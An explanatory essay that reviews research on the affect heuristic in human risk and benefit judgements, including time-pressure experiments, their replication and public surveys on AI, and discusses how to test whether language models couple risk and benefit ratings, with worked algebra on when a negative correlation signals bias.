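# The affect heuristic in language models: do they judge what they dislike as both riskier and less beneficial?

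## The question and the terms it needs

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky and how beneficial something is from their overall feeling about it. Psychologists proposed it around 2000 to explain why people who dislike a technology tend to rate its dangers high and its advantages low, even where one does not depend on the other. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same kinds of questions. Nobody has yet settled whether the models' answers show the same pattern or, if they do, whether anything that should be called affect causes it.

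Suppose an analyst preparing a briefing on electricity supply asks a model how dangerous nuclear power is on a scale from 1 to 7, and it answers 6. In a second conversation, where the model has no access to the first, she asks how useful nuclear power is on the same scale, and it answers 2. Either rating might be defensible by itself, but she cannot tell from the pair whether each rests on separate evidence or both come from a single unfavourable impression.

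The evidence on nuclear power's danger has little to do with the evidence on its usefulness. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) measures danger by deaths from accidents and air pollution per unit of electricity. For a European town of 150,000 people, that comes to at least 25 premature deaths a year if coal supplies all the power, and one death every 33 years if nuclear plants do. The evidence of usefulness includes the facts that nuclear plants generate about a tenth of the world's electricity and emit very little carbon dioxide. Our World in Data assumes 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986, whereas the World Health Organization in 2005 estimated a potential toll of 4,000. An analyst who switched to the higher number would have to raise her estimate of the risk, but would have no reason to change her estimate of how much electricity the plants supply.

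For this reason, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, use nuclear power as their example of something that should count as both risky and beneficial. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, go further and argue that risk and benefit in the world correlate positively, if at all, because societies tend to forbid dangerous activities that bring little good.

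### Risk, benefit and affect

In everyday speech, "risk" refers vaguely to situations in which something undesirable might happen. Analysts in many fields use the word more narrowly, to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to an influential reactor safety study of 1975. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill 500 people, its technical risk is 0.001 × 500, or 0.5 deaths a year. The same entry notes that technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how other people use the word, and that people's assessments of risk depend heavily on factors such as control and tampering with nature. A model that learned the word from ordinary text may well have learned the looser meaning.

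Benefit has no comparable standard definition. Skagerlund and colleagues asked people to rate activities from 1 (not at all beneficial) to 7 (extremely beneficial) according to their own attitude. The most useful definition is the good an activity does before subtracting its harms. A vaccine's benefit, for example, would be the infections it prevents, regardless of its side effects. Some raters will instead take "beneficial" to mean "worth it on balance" and subtract the risk before they answer. Their benefit ratings will then fall as their risk ratings rise, even if they have no bias.

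Affect, as Slovic and colleagues use the term, is a quick sense that something is good or bad, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Their examples are the feelings that quickly accompany the words "treasure" and "hate". For a language model, the term can only mean a measurable stand-in for that sense, such as a rating the model produces or a pattern in its internal states, and does not imply that the model feels anything.

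Valence is the position of a word, statement or state on a scale from bad to good. Slovic and colleagues describe an exercise in which a respondent wrote down the images that came to mind for two cities and scored each image from −2 to +2. The respondent gave "good beaches" +2 for San Diego and "busy airport" −2 for Denver.

Feelings that influence a decision can also come from something unrelated to it. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, imagine someone eating ice cream in a park on a sunny day when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. Their feeling about the child is integral affect, because it comes from the thing they have to decide about. Their good mood from the sunshine is incidental affect, because it has nothing to do with the child, though it may still influence the donation. In a model, the counterpart of integral affect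 would be an unfavourable evaluation of nuclear power itself, and the counterpart of incidental affect would be the influence of a distressing story earlier in the same conversation on an answer about something unrelated.

In the affect heuristic, people use their overall feeling about something to judge both its risks and its benefits. Slovic and colleagues propose that people's mental images of a thing carry positive and negative tags, and that people consult these tags because doing so is easier than weighing the pros and cons. Someone who learns that nuclear power has large benefits comes to view it more favourably and so infers that its risks are low, even though they heard nothing about the risks. Similarly, learning that its risks are high makes people view it less favourably and so judge its benefits to be lower. Experiments on people broadly support this account.

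### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units joined by a vast number of adjustable values called weights, which determine how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of data, much of it text written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. In post-training, developers refine the base model, partly by training it on chosen examples and partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't. Human attitudes can therefore enter the model through both the text it is trained on and people's preferences among its outputs.

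When the analyst types her question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The 6 she gets is therefore one random draw, and another run might give 5 or 7, so a serious test has to ask many times. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how winning or losing sums of money would feel, and simulated 30 participants per condition for each model in their main batch.

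They also found that the rest of the prompt can greatly change a model's answer to a question. Two of their models rated the same sums under several arrangements. Doubling a sum raised its rating by only 12 to 15 per cent, going by the fitted curves, when each sum had its own prompt. When one prompt contained all the sums, doubling a sum raised its rating by 83 to 97 per cent. The analyst faces a similar choice. Separate elicitation means asking for risk and benefit in independent conversations, as she did. Joint elicitation means asking for both in one conversation, where the model's first answer can become part of the context for its second.

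Between question and answer, the network converts the text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These are its activations, and researchers who can run the model on their own machines can record them. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for valence in them. They ran several hundred short passages through each model, some describing good states such as contentment and others bad states such as dread, and averaged the activations for each group at the middle layer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

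*v* = (average for good passages) − (average for bad passages)

Removing patterns that are also prominent in neutral text left a direction, *v*, in the space of possible activations. Reading valence means measuring how far a new activation lies along *v*. Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs, so that an activation *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* pushes the activations towards those of the good passages, and a negative *α* pushes them towards those of the bad ones.

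This kind of steering changes what models produce. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that pushing against a "good news" direction shifted 70 to 84 per cent of 50 neutral prompts towards negative valence in three small models. Berg and Kaiser paired steering with one of two meaningless place names, switched the steering off, and then had the model choose between the places. In five of the seven models they tested, the hidden trace of the steering robustly shifted the choice, even when the visible text was identical. Neither experiment measured risk or benefit, but they provide a way to alter an internal evaluation directly, whereas psychologists working with people have to rely on pictures, stories or new information.

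### Correlation, coupling and cause

Suppose the analyst asks her two questions about sixty technologies and finds that high risk ratings tend to accompany low benefit ratings. This inverse correlation doesn't yet show bias, because the riskier technologies on her list may in fact be less beneficial. Coal kills many more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, and Our World in Data puts its greenhouse gas emissions at more than a hundred times those of nuclear. A model that rated energy sources accurately, and counted low emissions as a benefit, could produce an inverse correlation without any bias. If risk and benefit are related at all in the world, they generally rise together, but a particular list of items may be an exception.

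Risk-benefit coupling is the stronger claim that the two estimates depend on each other more than the facts about the items justify. Let *R* and *B* be the risk and benefit ratings that the evidence supports for an item, and let the model's ratings be *R* + *e* and *B* + *u*, where *e* and *u* are errors. The affect heuristic predicts that these errors are negatively correlated across items, so that where the model overrates the risk, it tends to underrate the benefit. One test is to give the model information that bears only on the risk, such as the higher Chernobyl toll, and see whether its benefit rating falls. Coupling can also exist without an inverse correlation between the ratings. If the useful technologies on a list really are the dangerous ones, coupled errors may only weaken a positive correlation towards zero.

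The claim that something like affect causes the coupling needs separate evidence, because the coupling could have other causes. Articles hostile to nuclear power may call it both deadly and unnecessary, and a model imitating them would repeat both opinions without drawing on any overall evaluation. The wording of the analyst's questions might also hint at her own view, and a model trained to give answers that people like might match that view in both its risk and benefit ratings. To show that affect is the cause, researchers would have to identify a stand-in for the model's overall evaluation and show that changing it moves risk and benefit ratings in opposite directions. They would also have to rule out other explanations for the result, such as the intervention making every answer more pessimistic.

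If the ratings are coupled, the analyst's two numbers contain less independent information than they appear to, whatever the cause. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because a remedy for leading questions may not affect an evaluation inside the model.

### Reasons to expect coupling, and reasons to doubt it

The main reason to expect coupling is that models learn from people, whose own ratings of risk and benefit are coupled. Statistical models of text absorb human associations. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) examined word embeddings, an older technique that places each word at a point in space according to the words that appear near it. The positions closely matched the gender, class and racial associations that survey respondents gave words, though the paper notes that such associations do not always reflect material or historical realities. It did not examine risk and benefit,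 so it supports the expectation only by analogy.

Post-training might add to the effect. In one family of models, Berg and Kaiser found that the base model's choices hardly depended on hidden valence. The dependence emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

On the other hand, a model can in principle recall a death rate when asked about the risk of a power source and a share of electricity supply when asked about its benefit. Slovic and colleagues present the affect heuristic as a way to save effort when a judgement is complex or mental resources are short, and it is not obvious that a model saves anything by using it. Models also have no bodies. Slovic and colleagues draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's theory that experience links mental images to bodily states, and that these "somatic markers" later act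 as a warning or an incentive. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) says it is widely believed that heuristics and biases arise from human cognition and emotion, and are therefore unlikely in a language model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it could show such biases, it generated a denial.

Language models' lack of a body counts against their having affect in the human sense, but the heuristic requires only a summary evaluation that influences judgements of both risk and benefit. A network trained on human text could contain such an evaluation, though it is less clear whether it would use it. Marks and Vollberg found that their models' ratings of how outcomes would feel, which they stress are no evidence of feeling, did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the outcomes' monetary value did. A model may therefore produce a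 plausible report of how something would feel while its decisions depend on something else. No published study appears to have repeated the classic human experiment on language models and recorded both risk and benefit, so most of the evidence is indirect.

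## How people's judgements of risk and benefit move together

Psychologists noticed the inverse correlation about two decades before they tested its cause. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of a range of hazards. People rated motorcycles and nuclear power very high in risk and very low in benefit, and did the opposite for antibiotics and vaccinations (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, 2021). Later surveys found the same tendency for many other hazards.

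In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. A person's two ratings were further apart when their attitude was strongly positive or strongly negative than when it was close to neutral. Attitudes that influence the ratings would produce this result, but people may also form their attitudes by weighing risks against benefits, since someone who sees large benefits and small risks has good reason to approve. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) acknowledged another possibility, that people had been subtracting one quantity from the other and reporting the net figure on both scales. They ran two experiments rather than rely on these correlations alone.

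### Judging against the clock

If feeling is a shortcut, people should rely on it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, from bicycles and cellular phones to pesticides and explosives, for their risk and benefit to Australian society. The students used two seven-point scales, one for risk and one for benefit, in random order, and rated every item on the first scale before starting the second. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock counted down 5.2 seconds for each item, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

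A correlation coefficient runs from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together. At 0, the two have no linear relationship. The researchers calculated it in several ways and got very different results.

| Calculation | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, across all 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Average ratings, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
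| Each student's own ratings across 21 items, then averaged over students | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| All students' ratings of a single item, then averaged over the 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The correlations of average ratings are large because averaging cancels out differences between students and leaves their shared ranking of the items. That ranking may partly reflect facts. Cigarettes, for example, scored above 6 for risk and below 2 for benefit, which is hard to call a bias. The last row is more informative about the affect heuristic because it compares different students' ratings of the same item. It shows, for example, whether students who gave alcohol a higher risk rating than their classmates also gave it a lower benefit rating. Real differences between items, such as alcohol and solar power, cannot affect this correlation.

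Time pressure made the most difference on this measure. It made the correlation more negative for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 without time pressure to −0.71 with it. Thirteen items had a statistically significant negative correlation under time pressure, compared with two without it.

The evidence is weaker for any particular item. The difference between the two conditions was significant for only five items, and nuclear power, the standard example in this literature, was not one of them. Its correlation was −0.30 under time pressure, but with 28 students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to slightly above zero. The time pressure was also mild. Students under time pressure took about 101 seconds to rate the risks, or 4.4 seconds an item, and the others took about 127 seconds, or 5.5 seconds an item. Either one extra second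 of thought per item greatly weakens the link between the two judgements, or the small sample has exaggerated the effect.

### Changing one judgement by informing the other

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risk or the benefit of a technology and measured how they judged the other. They asked students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four groups, whose texts presented the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. The four groups add up to 219 students, although the paper also gives the total as 213.

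The texts were deliberately one-sided. Students in the low-risk group read that federal regulators work at every nuclear plant and that even the accident at Three Mile Island had not harmed anyone's health. Those in the high-benefit group read that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, while those in the low-benefit group read that it supplied only a small percentage. Students also read in the instructions that each technology had risks (or benefits) that the texts would not cover.

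After students read the low-risk text, their average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as expected. Their average benefit rating rose almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02, even though they had read nothing about benefits.

The four kinds of text and three technologies gave twelve such comparisons. In ten of them, the average rating of the attribute that the text left out moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. In the other two, students read that nuclear power or food preservatives were not very useful but did not come to see them as riskier. Finucane and colleagues divided each average change by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, and correlated the results for the two attributes. The correlation across the twelve comparisons was −0.75.

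Individual students' answers were much less consistent. The 219 students each rated three technologies, giving 657 trials, and the text changed the rating of the attribute it described in the intended direction in only half of them. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of trials, moved the opposite way in 23 per cent and stayed the same in 31 per cent. Finucane and colleagues emphasise these figures, but they are probably too favourable to the theory, because selecting the trials in which the text "worked" also selects students whose general opinion happened to drift in the right direction between the two sets of ratings. The effect exists on average, but across all 657 trials the other rating moved as predicted in 34 per cent, moved the opposite way in 22 per cent and did not change in 44 per cent.

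Even so, this experiment is much better evidence of risk-benefit coupling than a survey is. Nuclear power was the same technology for every student, and only the text differed, so facts about the technology cannot explain why one rating followed the other. But the experiment does not show that feeling linked the two ratings, because Finucane and colleagues did not ask students how they felt about the technologies before or after reading. A student might instead have reasoned that the government would be unlikely to take such trouble over an industry with little benefit.

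### The replication

The 2000 paper became one of the most cited in its field. It had 3,363 citations when Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) reported in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* that they knew of no direct replication. They also calculated a correlation of −0.74 across the original twelve comparisons, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to −0.30, so the data were compatible with anything from a modest relationship to a nearly perfect one.

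Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment twice with the original texts. They recruited Americans through MTurk and Britons through Prolific, two online platforms where people are paid to take part in studies. After exclusions they had 1,552 people, 776 from each platform, and 4,656 trials, about seven times as many as in the original. They registered their plans in advance. Counting the trials that moved in the right direction ignores the size of each change. They therefore added a statistical model that uses this information and allows for several ratings coming from the same person.

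The main finding held up in the study by Efendic and colleagues. Across the three technologies, judgements of risk and benefit had a strong negative relationship, and information about one generally moved judgements of the other in the opposite direction.

Emphasising low benefits was again the exception, as it did not change people's risk ratings. The affect heuristic in its simplest form does not predict this asymmetry. The low-benefit texts may have been too dull to make people dislike the technologies. Participants who read the one about natural gas, for example, learned that gas cannot power lighting or refrigeration. But in the original experiment gas was the only technology for which the low-benefit text had the predicted effect, so dullness is at best part of the explanation. Another possibility is that people think less of a technology's usefulness when they believe it is dangerous,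 but do not treat uselessness as a sign of danger, since a useless technology can still be safe.

The American participants also rated their current mood, a form of incidental affect, from unpleasant to pleasant and from deactivated to activated. Efendic and colleagues found evidence that the relationship between judgements of risk and benefit can depend on mood, which gives some support to an explanation based on feeling. However, they measured moods without trying to change them, and they say that neither their study nor the original shows that affect connects the two judgements. They think a more cognitive mechanism is still plausible.

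### How strong the correlation is, and in whom

People who rate both the risk and the benefit of an activity may adjust the second rating to look consistent with the first. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with 575 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35 and a list of 64 activities, including skydiving, buying stocks, vaccination and reading a book. One group rated only the risks, another rated only the benefits and a third rated both. In the group that rated both, the correlation between average risk and average benefit across the activities was −0.85. When the researchers paired the risk ratings from one group with the benefit ratings from another, the correlation was −0.86.

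A wish to appear consistent therefore cannot explain the correlation between the group averages. The result is weaker evidence for the affect heuristic than it might seem, because nobody in the separate groups rated both risk and benefit. People in the two groups may have shared the same feelings about the activities, but they also shared much of the same knowledge. In a follow-up study with students, taking ecstasy averaged 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit on a seven-point scale, while reading averaged 1.42 and 6.10. Few people would call either pair of ratings a mistake. The correlation also varied with the type of activity. It was −0.92 for health activities but only −0.35 for recreation, where items such as watching television offer little obvious risk or benefit. For individuals in the group that rated both, the correlation across activities averaged −0.50, much weaker than the correlation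 between the group averages.

The follow-up study also examined whether people who think more carefully show a weaker correlation. Its 41 students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students with higher scores tended to have weaker inverse correlations between risk and benefit, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence (partial correlation 0.32, p = 0.043). This fits the idea of a shortcut that reflection can override, but with so few students the result could easily be a fluke, and Skagerlund and colleagues advise caution.

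A far larger survey suggests the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccination and two uses of gene technology, and measured their "need for cognition", which is how much a person says they enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored high on it showed more of an inverse correlation, not less as the researchers had expected. Among the 635 people with the highest scores, the correlations between benefit and harm to humans ranged from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccination. Among the 500 with the lowest scores, all five correlations were positive, from 0.34 to 0.44.

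Taken at face value, this fits poorly with the idea that the inverse correlation comes from quick, unreflective judgement, and so does another of their findings. People with a high need for cognition rated harm and benefit very differently even when their attitude to the technology was neutral, whereas Alhakami and Slovic had found that the gap between the two ratings narrowed near neutral. Sleboda and Lagerkvist connect their results to research by Dan Kahan, who found that people with better numerical and reasoning skills disagree more sharply about climate change and nuclear power, possibly because they are better at finding reasons for what they already believe.

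The positive correlations may also have a less interesting explanation. Participants answered 16 questions about each of five technologies, and people who dislike mental effort (the low scorers) may have answered many of them without much thought. If each person gives the same number to every question, but some people give higher numbers than others, ratings of harm and benefit will correlate positively. The low scorers' average ratings were close together, as we would expect if they answered this way. On an 11-point scale, they rated vaccination 7.37 for benefit to humans and 6.79 for harm, while the high scorers gave it 8.69 and 4.35. The high scorers may simply have been expressing opinions, some of them well founded, that the low scorers did not have or did not bother to report.

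The correlation can also be very small. Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016), in *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, surveyed people in the United Kingdom about downloading files unlawfully. The correlation between perceived legal risk and perceived benefit was −0.153 among 658 people asked about music and −0.202 among 737 asked about eBooks. Squaring these correlations shows that one judgement explains only about 2 per cent of the variance in the other for music and 4 per cent for eBooks. Watson and colleagues call this a fairly strong effect because Finucane and colleagues had found an average correlation of −0.12 across people. However, that average is for students who were not under time pressure, and the average under time pressure was −0.37.

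The correlations may be small partly because the questions were specific. Watson and colleagues asked people how likely they thought they were to be caught sharing files and how harsh the punishment would be, rather than how risky file sharing was in general. Someone's love of free music need not affect their answers to such questions.

### What people think of AI

Surveys about AI show an inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but also a widespread belief that AI is both risky and beneficial. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or determining warfare. Each person rated a random 15 of them. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between average perceived risk and average perceived benefit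 was −0.524. Across people, it was −0.639, so those who gave AI higher risk ratings overall tended to give it lower benefit ratings. Some of the second correlation may come from the random selection, since a person given bleaker statements would rate AI as both riskier and less beneficial.

Participants also rated how positive or negative each development would be. Across the statements, this rating correlated at −0.80 with risk and 0.90 with benefit. Brauner and colleagues treat the rating as derived from people's views on risk and benefit. Under the affect heuristic, an overall feeling of liking or disliking comes first and shapes those views. Both accounts fit the correlations equally well, and a survey of this kind cannot show which is right.

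For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave the same statements to 119 academic AI experts. Across individual experts, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.295, less than half as strong as the public's, and the gap is too large to be a plausible accident of sampling. Experts may know enough to judge risk and benefit separately. But their ratings of self-driving cars differed from the public's in a way that fits the affect heuristic just as well. On scales from −100 to +100, the public rated the cars 36 for risk and 22 for benefit, while the experts rated them −11 and 55. The experts may have given these ratings because they knew more about the technology or because they liked it more. Research on other hazards does not settle whether expertise weakens the inverse correlation, and Sleboda and Lagerkvist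 describe the evidence as inconclusive.

Some developments scored high on both scales. The experts rated self-optimising AI at 30 for risk and 58 for benefit. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, found a similar combination for AI as a whole in a national survey of Chinese adults. On average, the 6,617 people in their main analysis rated AI's benefits at 4.97 out of 7 and its risks at 4.50. People who saw more risk were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept AI applications (a correlation of 0.11).

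Ratings of AI's risks and benefits can both be high on average and still be inversely correlated, because the people who are most worried about AI may also be the least impressed by it. But Ding and colleagues also found that people who reported knowing more about AI saw both more benefits and more risks. The same was true, to a much smaller extent, of people who were generally inclined to trust automated technology. One would not expect either result if liking AI simply made it seem safer.

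The form of the questions may have contributed. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both scales. The benefit statements also covered different topics (convenience, efficiency and lower costs) from the risk statements (lost jobs, privacy violations and biased algorithms). As with file sharing, a general impression may influence answers about particular harms and advantages less than it influences the answer to a single question about how risky something is.

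### What carries over to models

These studies provide no single human correlation to compare with a language model's. The correlations range from about −0.1 to −0.9, depending on the items, the questions and, above all, the method of calculation. If a model's average risk and benefit ratings of sixty technologies had a correlation of −0.8, the closest human equivalents would be the correlations of group averages, which were about as large and partly reflect the items' actual risks and benefits. Comparing the model's correlation with the −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found across students would not show that the model was more biased than people.

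The most informative of the human correlations is hard to reproduce with a language model. Finucane and colleagues could compare different people's judgements of the same item, such as alcohol, because their students had different opinions about it. Repeated answers from one model differ mainly because of random sampling, so they can't replace the opinions of different people.

The experiment with one-sided texts is much easier to adapt to language models, because it depends on changing the information rather than finding judges who disagree. One version would give a model the higher Chernobyl toll and then ask how useful nuclear power is. A full test would need to vary both the risk and the benefit information. If a model's risk ratings stayed the same after a low-benefit text, it would only be responding as people did in the replication, where their risk ratings didn't change either.

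## When a negative correlation is a bias and when it is not

A biased judge and an accurate one can produce exactly the same inverse correlation between risk and benefit ratings, as some simple algebra shows.

### A worked example

For each technology, let *r* be the risk that the evidence supports and *b* the benefit. Let *a* be the judge's affect, which is positive for things the judge evaluates as good and negative for things it evaluates as bad. Capital letters now stand for the ratings:

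*R* = *r* − *λa* + error

*B* = *b* + *μa* + error

The constant *λ* measures how strongly affect lowers the risk rating, and *μ* measures how strongly it raises the benefit rating. Both are zero for a judge who doesn't use the affect heuristic.

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing it by their two standard deviations gives the correlation. If affect has no connection with the facts, and the errors are independent of each other and of everything else, then

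cov(*R*, *B*) = cov(*r*, *b*) − *λμ* var(*a*)

where var(*a*) is the variance of affect, or how much it differs between technologies. The first term on the right describes the technologies, and the second describes the judge.

Suppose *r*, *b* and *a* each have a variance of 1, and *r* and *b* have a covariance of 0.2, so riskier technologies tend to be slightly more beneficial. Suppose also that *λ* and *μ* are both 0.8 and there is no random error. The covariance of the ratings is then 0.2 − 0.64, or −0.44. Affect also raises the variance of each rating to 1 + 0.64, or 1.64. The correlation between the ratings is therefore −0.44 / 1.64, or about −0.27, so a strong bias has changed a weak positive correlation of 0.2 into a weak negative one.

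A different list of technologies might include coal and solar power, and its true risks and benefits might correlate at −0.27. An unbiased judge would then produce the same correlation as the biased judge. To tell them apart, the analyst needs measurements of *r* and *b* that don't come from either judge, which she can subtract from the ratings to find each judge's errors. The biased judge's errors are −0.8*a* for risk and 0.8*a* for benefit, which correlate at −1, while the unbiased judge makes no errors. Death rates provide a measure of risk for power sources, but most technologies have no equivalent, and benefit rarely has an agreed unit.

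A correlation of zero wouldn't prove a judge is unbiased either. If true risk and benefit had a covariance of 0.64, the biased judge's ratings would be uncorrelated. Random error also makes coupling harder to detect. Adding independent errors with a variance of 1 to both ratings would shrink the biased judge's correlation from −0.27 to −0.17.

So far, affect has been pure prejudice. Someone might reply that a sensible judge likes things because they do more good than harm, and that affect of this kind can't distort anything. But it can. Let affect be a perfectly fair summary, *a* = *b* − *r*, and set *λ* and *μ* to only 0.2. The ratings become

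*R* = 1.2*r* − 0.2*b*

*B* = 1.2*b* − 0.2*r*

If true risk and benefit are uncorrelated, the ratings correlate at about −0.32. If they correlate at 0.2, the ratings correlate at −0.13. A small influence of affect on the ratings has a large effect here because affect now depends on both true risk and true benefit, so each rating partly reflects the other quantity directly.

Two equally dangerous technologies can get different risk ratings if their benefits differ. If both have a risk one standard deviation above average, the one with a benefit two standard deviations above average gets a risk rating of 0.8, and the one with a benefit two below gets 1.6. Subtracting *R* from *B* gives 1.4(*b* − *r*), so the judge would still rank technologies correctly by their overall merit. Fair affect therefore misleads someone who wants to know how dangerous each technology is, but not someone who only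 wants to know which is better on balance.

### Other explanations for the same correlation

The choice of items can produce a negative correlation by itself. If there were four equally common kinds of technology: risky and useful, risky and useless, safe and useful, and safe and useless, then risk and benefit would be uncorrelated. But researchers have little reason to ask about safe and useless things, since they aren't controversial. If a study leaves them out, the correlation across the remaining three kinds is −0.5, even if every rating is perfect. Including items that are obviously dangerous and useless has a similar effect. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed late-1970s ratings of 90 hazards and left out six, including terrorism and warfare, partly because they are inherently dangerous.

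Risk and benefit can also depend on each other in the world. A reactor that rarely breaks down may have fewer accidents and also generate more electricity, because it spends less time shut down. In other settings, larger rewards tend to carry more risk. *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (Pleskac and Hertwig, 2014) compared the size of rewards with the chance of getting them. In American roulette, a one-dollar bet on a single number wins $35 but succeeds on average once in 38 spins, while a bet on 18 numbers wins $1 and succeeds 18 times in 38. The same pattern appeared in 34,443 bets on British horse races and in a catalogue of bull semen, where the bulls whose daughters promised the most profit tended to have lower conception rates (a correlation of −0.39).

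"Risk" in these examples means the chance of missing out on a reward, not danger. Still, they show that a large benefit can be good evidence of a high risk. If the analyst's technologies followed this pattern, accurate ratings of risk and benefit would correlate positively, and she should be suspicious of a correlation near zero.

Alternatively, people may take "risk" to mean something closer to "bad on balance". Gregory and Mendelsohn proposed this after using hazards' other average ratings to predict their risk ratings. When they held constant several features, including people's estimates of yearly deaths and the threat to future generations, hazards that gave people more pleasure still had lower risk ratings (a standardised coefficient of −0.19), as did those with larger economic benefits (−0.14). They concluded that risk ratings are "net" ratings, from which people have already subtracted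 some of the benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, also argued that people confound risk and benefit, but they linked this to a person's overall evaluation of the activity.

These two accounts can be mathematically identical. The equation *R* = 1.2*r* − 0.2*b* describes both a judge whose fair affect influences the risk rating and one who deliberately subtracts a sixth of the benefit from the risk, then multiplies the result by 1.2. The second judge has made no mistake about the facts but is answering a different question. If true risk and benefit are uncorrelated, and an accurate judge takes "beneficial" to mean benefit minus risk, the two ratings correlate at −0.71, compared with −0.27 for the heavily biased judge. Defining "risky" and "beneficial" in the question should reduce this problem, though some people (or models) may ignore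 the definitions.

Gregory and Mendelsohn's results on dread fit an explanation based on feeling at least as well as one based on subtraction. Pleasure was twice as strongly related to dread (−0.38), which the questionnaire described as a gut reaction, as to perceived risk. Dread was also almost unrelated to estimated deaths.

People's habits in using rating scales, such as favouring high or low numbers, usually make the correlation across people more positive. This may have happened among the people in the Swedish survey who least enjoyed effortful thinking. People in that group used quite different parts of the 11-point scale, but Sleboda and Lagerkvist found that each person's ratings of harm and benefit to humans were only about 1.5 to 1.7 points apart on average. A language model may also favour high or low numbers. That doesn't affect a correlation across items, because adding the same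 amount to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, but it does affect comparisons between different models' ratings of one item.

Skagerlund and colleagues largely ruled out the wish to look consistent as an explanation for group averages. It is easier to rule out with a model, because the analyst can ask about risk and benefit in separate conversations, which keeps the first answer out of the second conversation. The analyst would still need to deal with the other explanations.

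### Correlations across items, people and repeated answers

The meaning of a correlation between risk and benefit ratings depends on what changes from one pair of ratings to the next. A correlation across items compares ratings of different technologies, while a correlation across people compares different people's ratings of the same technology. The two can have opposite signs in the same data. Among the Swedes who least enjoyed effortful thinking, ratings of harm and benefit to humans correlated positively across people for each of the five technologies, but the group's average ratings had a correlation of about −0.77 across the technologies. For example, the group on average rated pesticides as more harmful and less beneficial than vaccination.

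Correlations across people avoid real differences between items, but they also reflect differences in what people know and how they read the question. *Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users* reports a correlation of −0.31 between perceived risk and perceived benefit among 803 users in Germany. General attitude correlated at −0.18 with risk and 0.41 with benefit. If attitude were the only link between the two ratings, their correlation would be the product of these two correlations, or about −0.07. Most of the relationship must therefore come from something the attitude questions didn't capture. Those questions may have measured affect poorly, or people may have linked risk and benefit in some other way.

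Repeated answers from one model should not be treated as the answers of different people. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to simulate shoppers, usually drawing 50 answers to each prompt. They point out that human participants exist before the experiment, whereas simulated ones are "created on the fly" from the prompt. A person who dislikes nuclear power still dislikes it when asked the second question, but when a model gives each answer in a separate conversation, nothing comparable connects its seventeenth answer about risk with its seventeenth answer about benefit.

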